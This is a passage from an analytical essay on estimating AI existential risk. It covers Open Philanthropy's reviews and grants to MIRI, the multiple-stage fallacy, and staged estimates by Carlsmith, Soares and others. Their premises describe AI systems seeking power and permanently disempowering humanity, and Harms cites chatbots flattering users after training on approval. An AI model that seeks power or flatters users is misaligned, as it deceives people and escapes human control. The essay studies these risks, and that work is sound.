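His likelihood ratio was wrong because he had underestimated how probable the experts' silence was if the danger was real. Suppose he first put that probability at 0.1, because he assumed real experts would have spoken up, and the probability of silence about an imaginary danger at 0.9. With a prior of 20 percent, the silence would have lowered his credence in the cause to about 3 percent. Once he learned that no field was responsible for noticing the danger, more reasonable figures might be 0.8 and 0.95, which would lower his credence from 20 percent to only about 17 percent. Most of the recovery comes from correcting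 his earlier overreaction, so it doesn't require any new argument for the danger.

Karnofsky also had other reasons for changing his mind. Recent progress in machine learning made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might find it hard to see how an AI reached its conclusions. His opinion of effective altruists, a community devoted to doing as much good as possible, had also improved, and he became more inclined to trust their arguments. His greater trust in them is weaker evidence for anyone else, because they had introduced him to the idea. He said he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

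He published the shorter account on 6 September 2016. That day, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest MIRI had received until then. Open Philanthropy had already made the cause a priority, but it still had doubts about MIRI's research.

### The 2016 review and Dewey's assessment

Before deciding on that grant, Open Philanthropy extensively reviewed five pieces of work that MIRI had chosen as its best from 2015 and 2016. All five belonged to the Agent Foundations programme, which sought a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. One of its topics was logical uncertainty, meaning how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers.

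The exercise let the funder judge quality and relevance separately, which a count of publications would not have done. Some reviewers found a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar novel and impressive, but the funder tentatively concluded that the programme was less promising than other technical work on AI safety. According to the abstract of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), the advisers agreed that the work would probably be little use if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. The funder gave the money partly for MIRI's early work in describing the problem, and partly in the hope that its research would improve and that more researchers would enter the field.

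The advisers' point about deep learning is that MIRI may have chosen the wrong problem. A group can prove good theorems that turn out not to apply to the machines people build. In that case, publishing more would not have made MIRI much more likely to matter.

Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, gave his own view of MIRI's programme in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, and had settled for a simple one. If people build a powerful AI without really understanding how it reasons, they will make mistakes, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic. Basic science, such as the work of Einstein and Turing, has often uncovered truths that nobody could have predicted, and MIRI's programme could be basic science of this kind.

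Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes would be catastrophic, but he knew of no case in which such a complete theoretical description had helped anyone design or repair an actual AI system. He gave the programme about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if it matured and little other research took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent because he thought training AI to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising and would leave little for MIRI's approach to add.

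Part of Dewey's case was that few AI researchers championed the programme, which is close to the argument Karnofsky had just given up. Dewey handled it more carefully, considering whether MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual way of writing could explain the lack of interest. He thought they did in the case of MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure this work was a significant step forward in philosophy, because the few philosophers he knew to have examined it seriously thought so, yet it had won few advocates in the profession.

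For the work on AI, he had no comparable group of favourable outside experts. The advisers who had looked at it most closely, and who cared about the danger, were mostly unconvinced. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify an AI's values and how to build one that tolerates correction. If they had been ignoring MIRI out of snobbery, we would expect them to have ignored those topics too. Their lack of interest in Agent Foundations is therefore better evidence than a simple lack of endorsements, because snobbery is less likely to explain it.

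Dewey warned that parts of his assessment were very likely miscalibrated, though he didn't know which. Thoughtful people at MIRI were much more optimistic, and this raised the minimum credence he was willing to hold. His 10 percent is the probability that a whole line of research will be very helpful, so it doesn't contradict multifoliaterose's one in a billion for a single person playing a critical role. But it shows that an informed critic can judge research unfavourably and still give it a far from negligible chance of success.

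### The later grants

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, after a favourable new outside review had made the case for its research seem stronger. It gave MIRI another $2,652,500 in 2019 (a grant also listed by Good Ventures, its partner foundation) and $7,703,750 in 2020. With the first $500,000, the total is about $14.6 million.

In 2019 and again in 2020, the funder wrote that it saw the advantages and drawbacks much as before, and that a committee's combined judgments had set the figure, so the rising amounts don't show a rising opinion of MIRI's results. The favourable review of 2017 is evidence about the research, while the later grants mostly repeat a judgment the funder had already made. The later grants do affect how much an outsider should have expected from MIRI afterwards, because it now had the few million dollars a year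 that Muehlhauser had said it lacked in 2012.

### MIRI's turn away from technical research

In 2018 MIRI told its supporters that it had begun new lines of research in 2017 and would keep the results private by default. At the end of 2020 it reported that progress had been slow. Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in this work to make it their main focus.

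In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. It now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. Much of its remaining technical work was about how such a halt could function. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

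A critic can take this as the confirmation that was missing in 2012, since a funded team had tried for years and by its own account had not succeeded. MIRI's explanation is that the problem is very hard and time is short. Both can be true, and an example shows how much the evidence supports each. Suppose a reader thinks MIRI was equally likely to be strong or weak, and the problem equally likely to be manageable or very hard.

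| Possibility | Before | Probability of giving up on the research | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong group, manageable problem | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Strong group, very hard problem | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Weak group, manageable problem | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Weak group, very hard problem | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The probability that MIRI was strong falls from 50 percent to 36, and the probability that the problem is very hard rises from 50 percent to 68. The reader can then separate these two explanations by looking at what other researchers have achieved. If others have solved the problem, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability that MIRI was strong drops to about 13 percent. If everyone else has failed too, that probability rises back to 47 percent.

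The example treats "the problem" as one thing, but MIRI worked on particular approaches to it. Dewey thought in 2017 that another approach was more promising, so if MIRI's research failed, it may have chosen poorly, and making AI safe may be hard only with the approach it took. MIRI's 2024 announcement was also partly a judgment about timing. A group whose research was going well but needed 30 more years might reasonably give it up if it expected dangerous AI in ten.

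To the extent that the failure shows AI is hard to make safe, it counts against the last step of the discounting argument. A danger that capable people have tried and failed to remove is more serious than one nobody has tried to remove. MIRI's technical record could therefore lower a reader's opinion of MIRI while slightly raising their credence in the cause.

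## Multiplying the stages of the case for AI risk

Readers who can follow the arguments about AI lose little confidence in the cause when they learn that MIRI's record is weak. To convince them that the danger is small, a critic has to estimate the danger itself. The usual method is to list the things that must all happen before AI destroys us, give each a probability, and multiply. The product shrinks quickly, since ten stages at 60 percent each come to 0.6 percent. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should reason this way, but other people who take AI risk seriously have done so, with results ranging from a fraction of a percent to 77 percent.

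### How a staged estimate works and goes wrong

To build a staged estimate, a forecaster finds a chain of events that leads to some outcome and applies the product rule, giving each stage a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. The difficulty lies in imagining how much one would have learned by the time the earlier events had happened. Suppose there are two ways the world might be, and they are equally likely. In the dangerous world, AI is hard to control and institutions handle it badly, so each of five stages on the way to catastrophe has a probability of 0.95. In the forgiving world, each has a probability of 0.25. (This example is invented, as are the other figures in this section that belong to no named person or work.) Averaged over the two worlds, every stage has a probability of 0.6, and 0.6⁵ is about 8 percent. The true probability of catastrophe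 is

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent, about five times as high. The table follows the calculation stage by stage.

| Stage | Probability of the dangerous world before this stage | Probability of passing, given the earlier stages | Correct running product | Running product using 0.6 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 79% | 0.80 | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.90 | 44% | 22% |
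| 4 | 98% | 0.94 | 41% | 13% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.95 | 39% | 8% |

Someone who assigns 0.6 to each of the five stages has judged each one correctly on its own. But once three stages have gone badly, the world is almost certainly the dangerous one, so the remaining two are likely to go badly too.

Ignoring the dependence between stages can also make the product too high. If an AI does enormous visible damage at the fourth stage, governments may react so strongly that a takeover at the fifth becomes less likely. A forecaster who ignores that reaction will overestimate the probability of takeover.

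Forecasters who are reluctant to give probabilities close to 1 get a final probability that is too low, even when the stages are independent. If ten stages each deserve a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.90. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 0.9 gets 0.35. Each estimate looks reasonable on its own, but the error grows with the number of stages.

Finally, the product only covers catastrophes that happen through the listed chain. If that chain has a 5 percent probability, and catastrophe has a 4 percent chance of happening some other way when the chain breaks, the total probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.8 percent.

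### Silver's estimate of Trump's chances

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the news site FiveThirtyEight, published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". It listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each stage, and about a 2 percent chance of passing all six.

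Trump had passed four of the six stages by late March 2016, when prediction markets gave him a 75 percent chance of the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped create, points out that Silver's figures implied only 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, for the two remaining stages. A low estimate in advance may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer mistake was assuming that, even after passing four stages, Trump would have no better than even odds at each of the others.

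Yudkowsky used this case in 2016 to introduce the multiple-stage fallacy, his name for reaching a misleadingly low probability by splitting a claim into many stages and multiplying guessed probabilities. He listed the three errors described above and wrote that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities don't adjust them enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages is much less informative than watching him do it. He also wrote that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

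Yudkowsky also thought that research on overconfidence makes the problem worse. The market's 75 percent implied roughly an 80 percent chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90 percent chance that he would then get through the convention. Without a market, a reader of that research might have rejected both figures as overconfident. Yudkowsky concluded that a person who refuses to give probabilities that high can drive the probability of anything down to zero, and he called staged estimation "a doomed methodology".

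His original post said that alternative routes did not seem critical to Silver's error. Arbital later cited the case as an example of such routes, because Trump won enough delegates at the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

Silver's error had other possible causes. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver's team had initially compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two weak candidates from an earlier race. In *Did data journalism lose*, the Princeton analyst Sam Wang also criticized the six-stage theory, but he emphasized keeping one's biases out of the analysis. He thought an observer could have recognized Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. A forecaster who had underestimated Trump's support would have given a low estimate with or without stages.

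In May 2016 Silver published a retrospective, and the MetaFilter discussion *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his view that 2 or 5 percent had been too low, but that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate". To get 10 to 15 percent from six stages, he would have needed an average of about 70 percent per stage instead of 50. A forecaster could easily miss a difference of that size at any one stage, but over six stages it raises the final probability by a factor of six to ten.

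### Experiments on splitting an event

Psychologists have studied how people's estimates change when someone splits an event into parts. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. A description has more or less "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

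s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support. Describing something in more detail tends to raise its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

In one of their experiments, participants estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. One group gave natural causes an average of 58 percent. Another group estimated natural causes in separate categories, giving 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 percent. To check whether people were treating the question as a hint about the answer, the researchers asked others what percentage of couples had a number of children equal to the last digit of the participant's phone number. The digit obviously carried no information, but the average percentages for the different digits still added up to more than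 100.

Experts make the same mistake. For *Medicine in words and numbers*, researchers gave experts three medical cases and asked for the probability of each possible diagnosis. Some respondents got a short list with a general "other" category, and the rest got a long list that named the diagnoses included in "other". In all three cases the probabilities added up to more than 100 percent, and the excess was significantly larger with the long list.

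These results bear on staged estimates because each stage is a point where the outcome can fail to happen. Silver's list in effect unpacked "Trump loses" into six descriptions while leaving "Trump wins" as one. *Support Theory* predicts that this lowers the judged probability of winning. If winning has a support of 4 and losing has 6, the judged probability of winning is 40 percent. If the list raises the support for losing to 9, that probability falls to 31 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the election.

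The experiments don't show that the unsplit estimate is more accurate. In the causes-of-death example, the group given the split question came closer to the truth, since well over 90 percent of American deaths have natural causes. A list of stages may similarly remind a forecaster of real obstacles.

Studies of conjunctions help explain why a product often seems too low. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* describes an early experiment in which the psychologist Wyer told participants how common two attributes were, using words such as "rarely" and "usually". Participants then estimated how likely a person was to have each attribute and how likely to have both. Their estimates for both attributes together closely tracked the product of the separate estimates but were systematically higher. Hundreds of later studies have also found that people overestimate conjunctions.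 So when a staged estimate comes out below a forecaster's overall impression, the impression may be too high.

*The Probabilities of Unique Events* describes an experiment on one-off events, which resemble AI catastrophe more than attributes or causes of death do. Each of 39 participants estimated the probabilities of two events and of both happening. On 56 percent of trials, the three answers could not all be right. For example, if someone gives two events probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 but their conjunction only 0.3, the probability that neither happens would have to be 1 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.3, or −0.2. Participants gave inconsistent answers on 62 percent of trials when they estimated the conjunction first, and on 51 percent when they estimated the separate events first.

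Splitting an outcome into alternative routes does not reliably raise its judged probability either. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* examined a finding by Karmarkar and Kupor that people consider an outcome less likely after learning of several pathways to it and the probability of each. Pathways with probabilities of 5, 4 and 3 percent add up to 12 percent, but a reader may mainly notice that each number is small. Across six experiments, a small proportion of participants who gave very low answers produced at least part of the effect, and helping people understand the information reduced it.

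None of these experiments had people estimate a chain of conditional probabilities about a new technology. They give good reason to expect that the layout of an estimate will affect the answer, but readers can't use them to correct a particular estimate of AI risk.

### The reply in defence of multiplying

The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying the correct conditional probabilities for a series of stages gives the correct probability that all of them occur. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called one of his posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. The post had estimated the chance that people frozen after death through cryonics could be revived.

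Kaufman replied that he had estimated every probability on the assumption that nothing earlier had gone wrong, and had said so in a footnote. He agreed that people find it hard to update on purely hypothetical successes, and considered this a reason to trust such estimates less. He had tried to allow for this difficulty. For instance, he thought cost was unlikely to prevent revival as a computer simulation, because any society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He left out other routes because he gave the main alternative, physical revival, less than a 0.1 percent chance of working. He conceded that the first version of his model had too many categories for "other" failures, which together came to 75 percent. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

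He then pointed to businesses, which routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the fraction who get through each step. He said these estimates do pretty well, and much better than a single guess at the final figure. The comparison supports the arithmetic, but a business can count how many people got through each step last month. Forecasters have no such counts for AI catastrophes, so they have to estimate the conditional probabilities by judgment.

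But someone who gives up stages altogether and says only that the danger has many routes, without giving any numbers, may be making the opposite mistake of slightly overestimating many possibilities. Other people can't check this or find out where they disagree. People can then use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" as an excuse for not saying how likely anything is. A more useful objection identifies the stage whose probability is too low, or the route that the forecaster left out.

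### Staged estimates of AI risk

One early estimate came from a commenter in the August 2010 threads who doubted that an AI would improve itself explosively. The commenter expected progress to depend on building more hardware and thought that not giving the machine its own credit card would be an effective safeguard. Two days later, the commenter estimated a 30 percent chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen AIs capable of improving themselves would do so explosively, a 10 percent chance that this would happen without adequate safeguards, and a 10 percent chance that the unguarded AI would then go rogue. Multiplied together, these give a 0.3 percent chance of a disaster like the one in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film in which a defence computer takes control of the world.

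The commenter called this 0.3 percent risk "completely unacceptable". The calculation had made a sceptic more worried, although a critic might cite a similar figure as a reason to ignore the subject. It also treated the repeated attempts as dependent. The commenter gave the first attempt a 10 percent chance of becoming explosive, and 24 independent attempts at 10 percent would give a 92 percent chance that at least one did. The 30 percent figure makes sense if the main uncertainty is whether explosive improvement is possible at all, because that would affect every attempt.

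Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed estimate in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave the following probabilities for events by 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones happen.

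| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
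| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. Fairly small changes to the figures would produce such a rise. For example, if the first five were 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, the product would be above 10 percent.

In a shorter version of the argument with three premises, Carlsmith assigns 65 percent to the systems becoming feasible, 35 percent to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 20 percent to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5 percent. If the original estimate had been low only because of the number of stages, halving that number should have raised the result. The agreement is weak evidence against that explanation, because the same person supplied both sets of numbers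 and knew what the longer version implied.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report and thought 5 percent was much too low. For the three-premise version he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Comparing the stages shows that the two men disagreed mostly about what happens once the systems exist. Their figures for whether the systems will be feasible by 2070 differ by a factor of only 1.3, but their figures for the difficulty of making them safe differ by a factor of 2.7, and those for the resulting catastrophe by almost 5.

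Soares also objected to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs a long chain of events. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and wrote that people kept imagining he thought this about catastrophe instead. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI to make things go well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organizations that build the AI have to work well enough internally to use it for good. He thought failure at any of these was enough for ruin, which he considered more than 90 percent likely within our lifetimes.

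In this version, survival has the stages, so the possible errors all favour pessimism. If each of the three requirements has a probability of 0.6, multiplying them as if they were independent gives survival a 22 percent chance. But a world with competent institutions is more likely to meet all three. If the two worlds from the earlier example are now one where things go right and one where they go wrong, the correct figure is 44 percent. Soares's argument therefore needs the same care with conditional probabilities as Carlsmith's, and also a reason to believe that each requirement is indispensable.

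Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a far lower figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at the cost of human labour or less, by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
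| They find a way for the AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running it drops below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| Companies develop and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
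| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent, mostly because of the first five steps. The last five, which cover possible disruptions, have a combined probability of 38 percent, and without them the total would still be only 1.1 percent. To reach 10 percent with the last five unchanged, the first five would need an average probability of about 77 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that probabilities high enough to give more than 10 percent were unreasonable. A critic who believes that one technical success makes the next much easier will not find 77 percent excessive, because AI able to do most research could also help to design cheaper chips and better robots.

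The estimate also doesn't measure existential risk. A dangerous AI might not need cheap robots or low running costs, and one that arrives in 2050 is as dangerous as one that arrives in 2040. Using 0.4 percent as an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe would assume that an AI must meet the estimate's economic requirements to do harm.

### Multiplying the chances that each way of surviving fails

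*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles may prevent extremely powerful AI, humanity may ban it, the AI's goals may not lead it to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would. Humanity survives if at least one of these works, so destruction requires all four to fail. The time frame is a few thousand years, and "destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

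They multiply the probabilities that each of the four stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. If each story has a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the probability of destruction is 66 percent, and if each has a 90 percent chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Someone who has most hope in the AI's goals might give a 10 percent chance of success to scientific obstacles, 20 percent to a ban, 50 percent to goals and 40 percent to oversight, for a risk of 21.6 percent. Someone who puts more faith in a ban might give them 5, 30, 20 and 10 percent, for a risk of 48 percent.

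Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5 percent because each story faces serious difficulties. For example, competition makes a ban hard to agree on, and oversight would have to be extremely reliable for a very long time. If obstacles and bans together have an 80 percent chance of saving us, a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI remains. Keeping the total risk to 5 percent then requires at least a 75 percent chance that good goals or oversight will protect us. An optimist who puts the risk below 1 in 1,000 would need to give each story, on average, about an 82 percent chance of succeeding if all the earlier ones failed.

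Cappelen and colleagues present this as shifting the burden of proof. Critics of a long argument for doom usually look for a doubtful premise, whereas anyone confident of survival has to say which survival story they expect to come true and why. This is a reasonable demand, but the probability of destruction doesn't depend on who has the burden of proof. An optimist can do the same thing as Yudkowsky's motivated sceptic, by adding survival stories until the product is tiny. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a category for other stories, but see no obvious reason why this would justify strong optimism.

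Comparison with Soares shows how much the layout can matter. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question gets a 6.25 percent risk of destruction from four ways of surviving, any one of which is enough, and an 87.5 percent risk from three requirements for survival, all of which must be met. Both layouts describe the same future, so at least one set of answers must be wrong. They could find the inconsistency by asking whether solving the alignment problem would be enough by itself, as one of the survival stories implies, or whether the organizations that build the AI would also have to use it well.

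Dependence between failures matters here too. If we struggle to give an AI good goals because we don't understand what it is doing, the same ignorance will weaken oversight. Someone who estimates the two stories separately will then underestimate the risk of destruction, as in the two-worlds example. Cappelen and colleagues ask for the right conditional probabilities, but their sample figures are illustrations, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether a person who supplies their own figures has adjusted them enough for dependence.

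### Bentham's Bulldog's estimate and the reply

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used five stages in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reply *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by the MIRI researcher Max Harms, reproduces his figures and gives a version of the stages that Bentham's Bulldog accepted as accurate:

- There is a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds AI that could plausibly seize power.
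- If somebody does, there is a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes it safe enough.
- If that fails, there is a 70 percent chance that better alignment methods solve the problem.
- If those fail too, there is a 60 percent chance that people notice dangerous behaviour, shut the AI down and ban it until they can make it safe.
- If they don't, there is a 20 percent chance that the AI is unable to defeat humanity.

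The probability that all five protections fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. Like the 2010 commenter, Bentham's Bulldog did not find a low number reassuring. He thought a given person was more likely to die from an AI takeover than from a car accident, and he encouraged readers to find jobs in alignment research.

He had anticipated the charge of committing the multiple-stage fallacy, and answered that he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier ones. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because once Trump had passed three stages, he would very probably pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that had given no early warnings would still not be certain to kill everyone.

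Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but thought that people who say they have conditioned on the earlier stages may not have done it well. He objected in particular to the suggestion that a reader should take the outside view on each step. As a counterexample, he divided the next hundred years into one-year stages. Someone who knows nothing about a year such as 2093 might give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI in that year. Giving every year the same chance implies a 63 percent probability that humanity dies within the century. An estimate that seems cautious for one stage can therefore produce an extreme overall result, which in this case exaggerates the danger. Each estimate has to describe the particular world in which the earlier stages have already happened.

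Harms also questioned what the first stage measures. Bentham's Bulldog confirmed that his 10 percent covered all time into the very distant future and included the possibility of a global ban. MIRI is campaigning for such a ban, so Harms rejected treating that possibility as a reason for calm. Removing the first stage raises the total only from 2.6 to 2.9 percent, which is Bentham's Bulldog's probability for the book's actual thesis, about what happens *if* someone builds the AI.

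More of the disagreement concerns the 70 percent chance that ordinary training is enough. Bentham's Bulldog had argued that training rewards AI systems for behaving in ways people like, and that existing systems are nice and friendly. Harms cited chatbots that were not, including Microsoft's Sydney, xAI's Grok and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users after training on their approval. He also argued that training on human approval teaches an AI to say what people want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. In conversation, Bentham's Bulldog conceded that the systems had been not so much "nice" as lacking in agency, meaning that they did not pursue goals of their own. If so, their behavior is weaker evidence about future systems that do have such goals. Harms also corrected his criticism that Bentham's Bulldog relied on one specific training technique, after learning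 that the technique's name was shorthand for ordinary alignment methods in general.

Harms listed several routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to commit mass murder, a single rogue AI might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were safe, or people might gradually lose control of an economy in which they could no longer compete. Bentham's Bulldog had considered deliberate misuse separately and given it 8 percent, about three times his 2.6 percent for misaligned AI. If the two don't overlap, his total is between 10 and 11 percent, so quoting only the 2.6 percent leaves out most of the risk he estimated.

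How much the 2.6 percent should rise depends mainly on the middle stages. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and better methods may be less likely to solve it. Suppose a reader therefore lowers their chance of success from 70 to 50 percent, and the chance of a timely shutdown from 60 to 40 percent. The risk becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 6.5 percent. The reader might instead keep the shutdown figure at 60 percent, reasoning that an AI that remains unsafe after two attempts to fix it will probably frighten people into acting. Choosing between these adjustments requires evidence about whether misalignment becomes apparent early and how governments respond when it does.

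## Testing whether the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning, applied to another subject, leads to a conclusion known to be false. A reader can test an argument about AI by applying its reasoning to a different subject. If the premises are true of that subject but the conclusion is false, the reasoning is faulty, even if it seemed convincing when applied to AI. Ord made this kind of objection when he said that MacAskill's prior would nearly rule out extinction.

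In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Shulman pointed out that most laboratories working on malaria vaccines will never invent one. He was explaining why work with a small chance of success can still be worthwhile, but his example can also test whether the discounting argument proves too much. Few laboratories ever make a decisive discovery, so it is reasonable to conclude that one that has published very little probably won't matter. But the last step of the discounting argument would then lower our credence that malaria is a serious disease, which is absurd.

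A critic can fairly answer that we know about malaria from other sources, whereas in 2010 many people had heard about the danger from AI only from MIRI. A closer comparison is the danger of nuclear weapons, which at first hardly anyone except its discoverer took seriously.

### Yudkowsky's reductio of 2010

A reductio ad absurdum refutes a claim by deriving something absurd from it. In the comments under *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, Yudkowsky tried this on multifoliaterose's rule about when someone may think themselves the most important person in history. His example was reflective decision theory, which would let an AI reason about modifying itself. He considered it key to Friendly AI, and said that practically nobody was working on such problems. Spelled out, his reasoning was:

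1. Nobody without visible, decisive results can have good reason to believe that they matter this much.
2. Suppose someone could know that reflective decision theory is critical to Friendly AI.
3. Practically nobody else is working on it.
4. The few people who do work on it could then know that they matter this much, which contradicts the first step.
5. So nobody can know that the theory is critical, and MIRI was mistaken to start working on it.

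The conclusion is about a technical question in AI, but it comes from a rule about what people may believe about themselves. If 100,000 researchers took up the theory tomorrow, the conclusion would no longer follow, although nothing about AI would have changed. Yudkowsky thought anyone who learns about Friendly AI this way is "producing noise" in their own brain.

The fourth step is weaker than the others. Someone can know that a problem is critical and neglected without being the most important person in history. One commenter, crediting Shulman, pointed out that if Yudkowsky died in a car accident the next day, other people would probably take up these questions once they became urgent. The reductio therefore needs a broader target or an extra premise that nobody else will do the work in time. It does work against a rule that nobody may believe their own work is uniquely important.

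Facts about people can also sometimes support conclusions about a problem. If thousands of capable researchers had examined reflective decision theory and found no use for it, that would be a good reason to doubt its importance. Yudkowsky in effect granted this when he wrote that the principle would be reasonable in a much more competent world. He thought the actual world had failed on simpler issues, such as cryonics, which few people had signed up for. He refuted a rule that gives the same answer whether or not competent people have examined the problem.

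### khafra's rejoinder

One reader voted for the reductio because it was clever, while another voted against it for that reason, calling it a technicality that depended on the interpretation most convenient for Yudkowsky. A user called khafra then suggested a less strict reading, in which the principle describes a reference class of people who believe they are among the most important in the world but haven't yet done anything visible to justify it. On this reading, belonging to the class can lower the probability that Yudkowsky is that important by a large likelihood ratio, but khafra left open whether this outweighs the evidence about AI risk and the shortage of serious work on it.

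multifoliaterose agreed that this was what he had meant. Someone else replied that if the post only defined a class and pointed out that Yudkowsky belonged to it, there was little left to do except read what he had written about Friendly AI.

khafra gave no figure for the likelihood ratio, and its direction depends on the comparison. Suppose that 10 people in a billion will turn out to be decisive, and that five of them believe so in advance. (This section's worked examples all use invented figures.) If 100,000 other people believe the same about themselves, only about 1 believer in 20,000 is right. That is a poor rate, but it is 5,000 times better than the rate for the whole population. Compared with a stranger picked at random, the belief is evidence in a person's favour.

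A researcher's belief that their work is hugely important counts against them only when they are compared with other people doing similar work. If a reader gives a project a 10 percent chance of mattering, and this belief is five times as common among researchers whose work will not matter as among those whose work will, then learning that the researcher holds it lowers the probability to about 2 percent. Strong evidence that the danger is real and neglected, with a likelihood ratio of 20, would then raise it to about 31 percent.

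The discounting argument therefore has several versions, and an objection to one may leave another untouched.

| Version | What defeats it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody without results can have good reason to think their work decisive | The reductio, or one clear counterexample | Nothing |
| People who think so are usually wrong, so the probability should fall | Only a count of similar cases, or strong evidence about this one | A discount of uncertain size |
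| The group probably doesn't matter, so the danger probably isn't real | The malaria laboratory | A small loss of credence, mostly for people who relied on the group's word |

multifoliaterose moved from the first version to the second when he accepted khafra's reading. A class whose members are usually wrong could not by itself justify his probability of one in a billion.

### Leo Szilard in 1934 and in 1939

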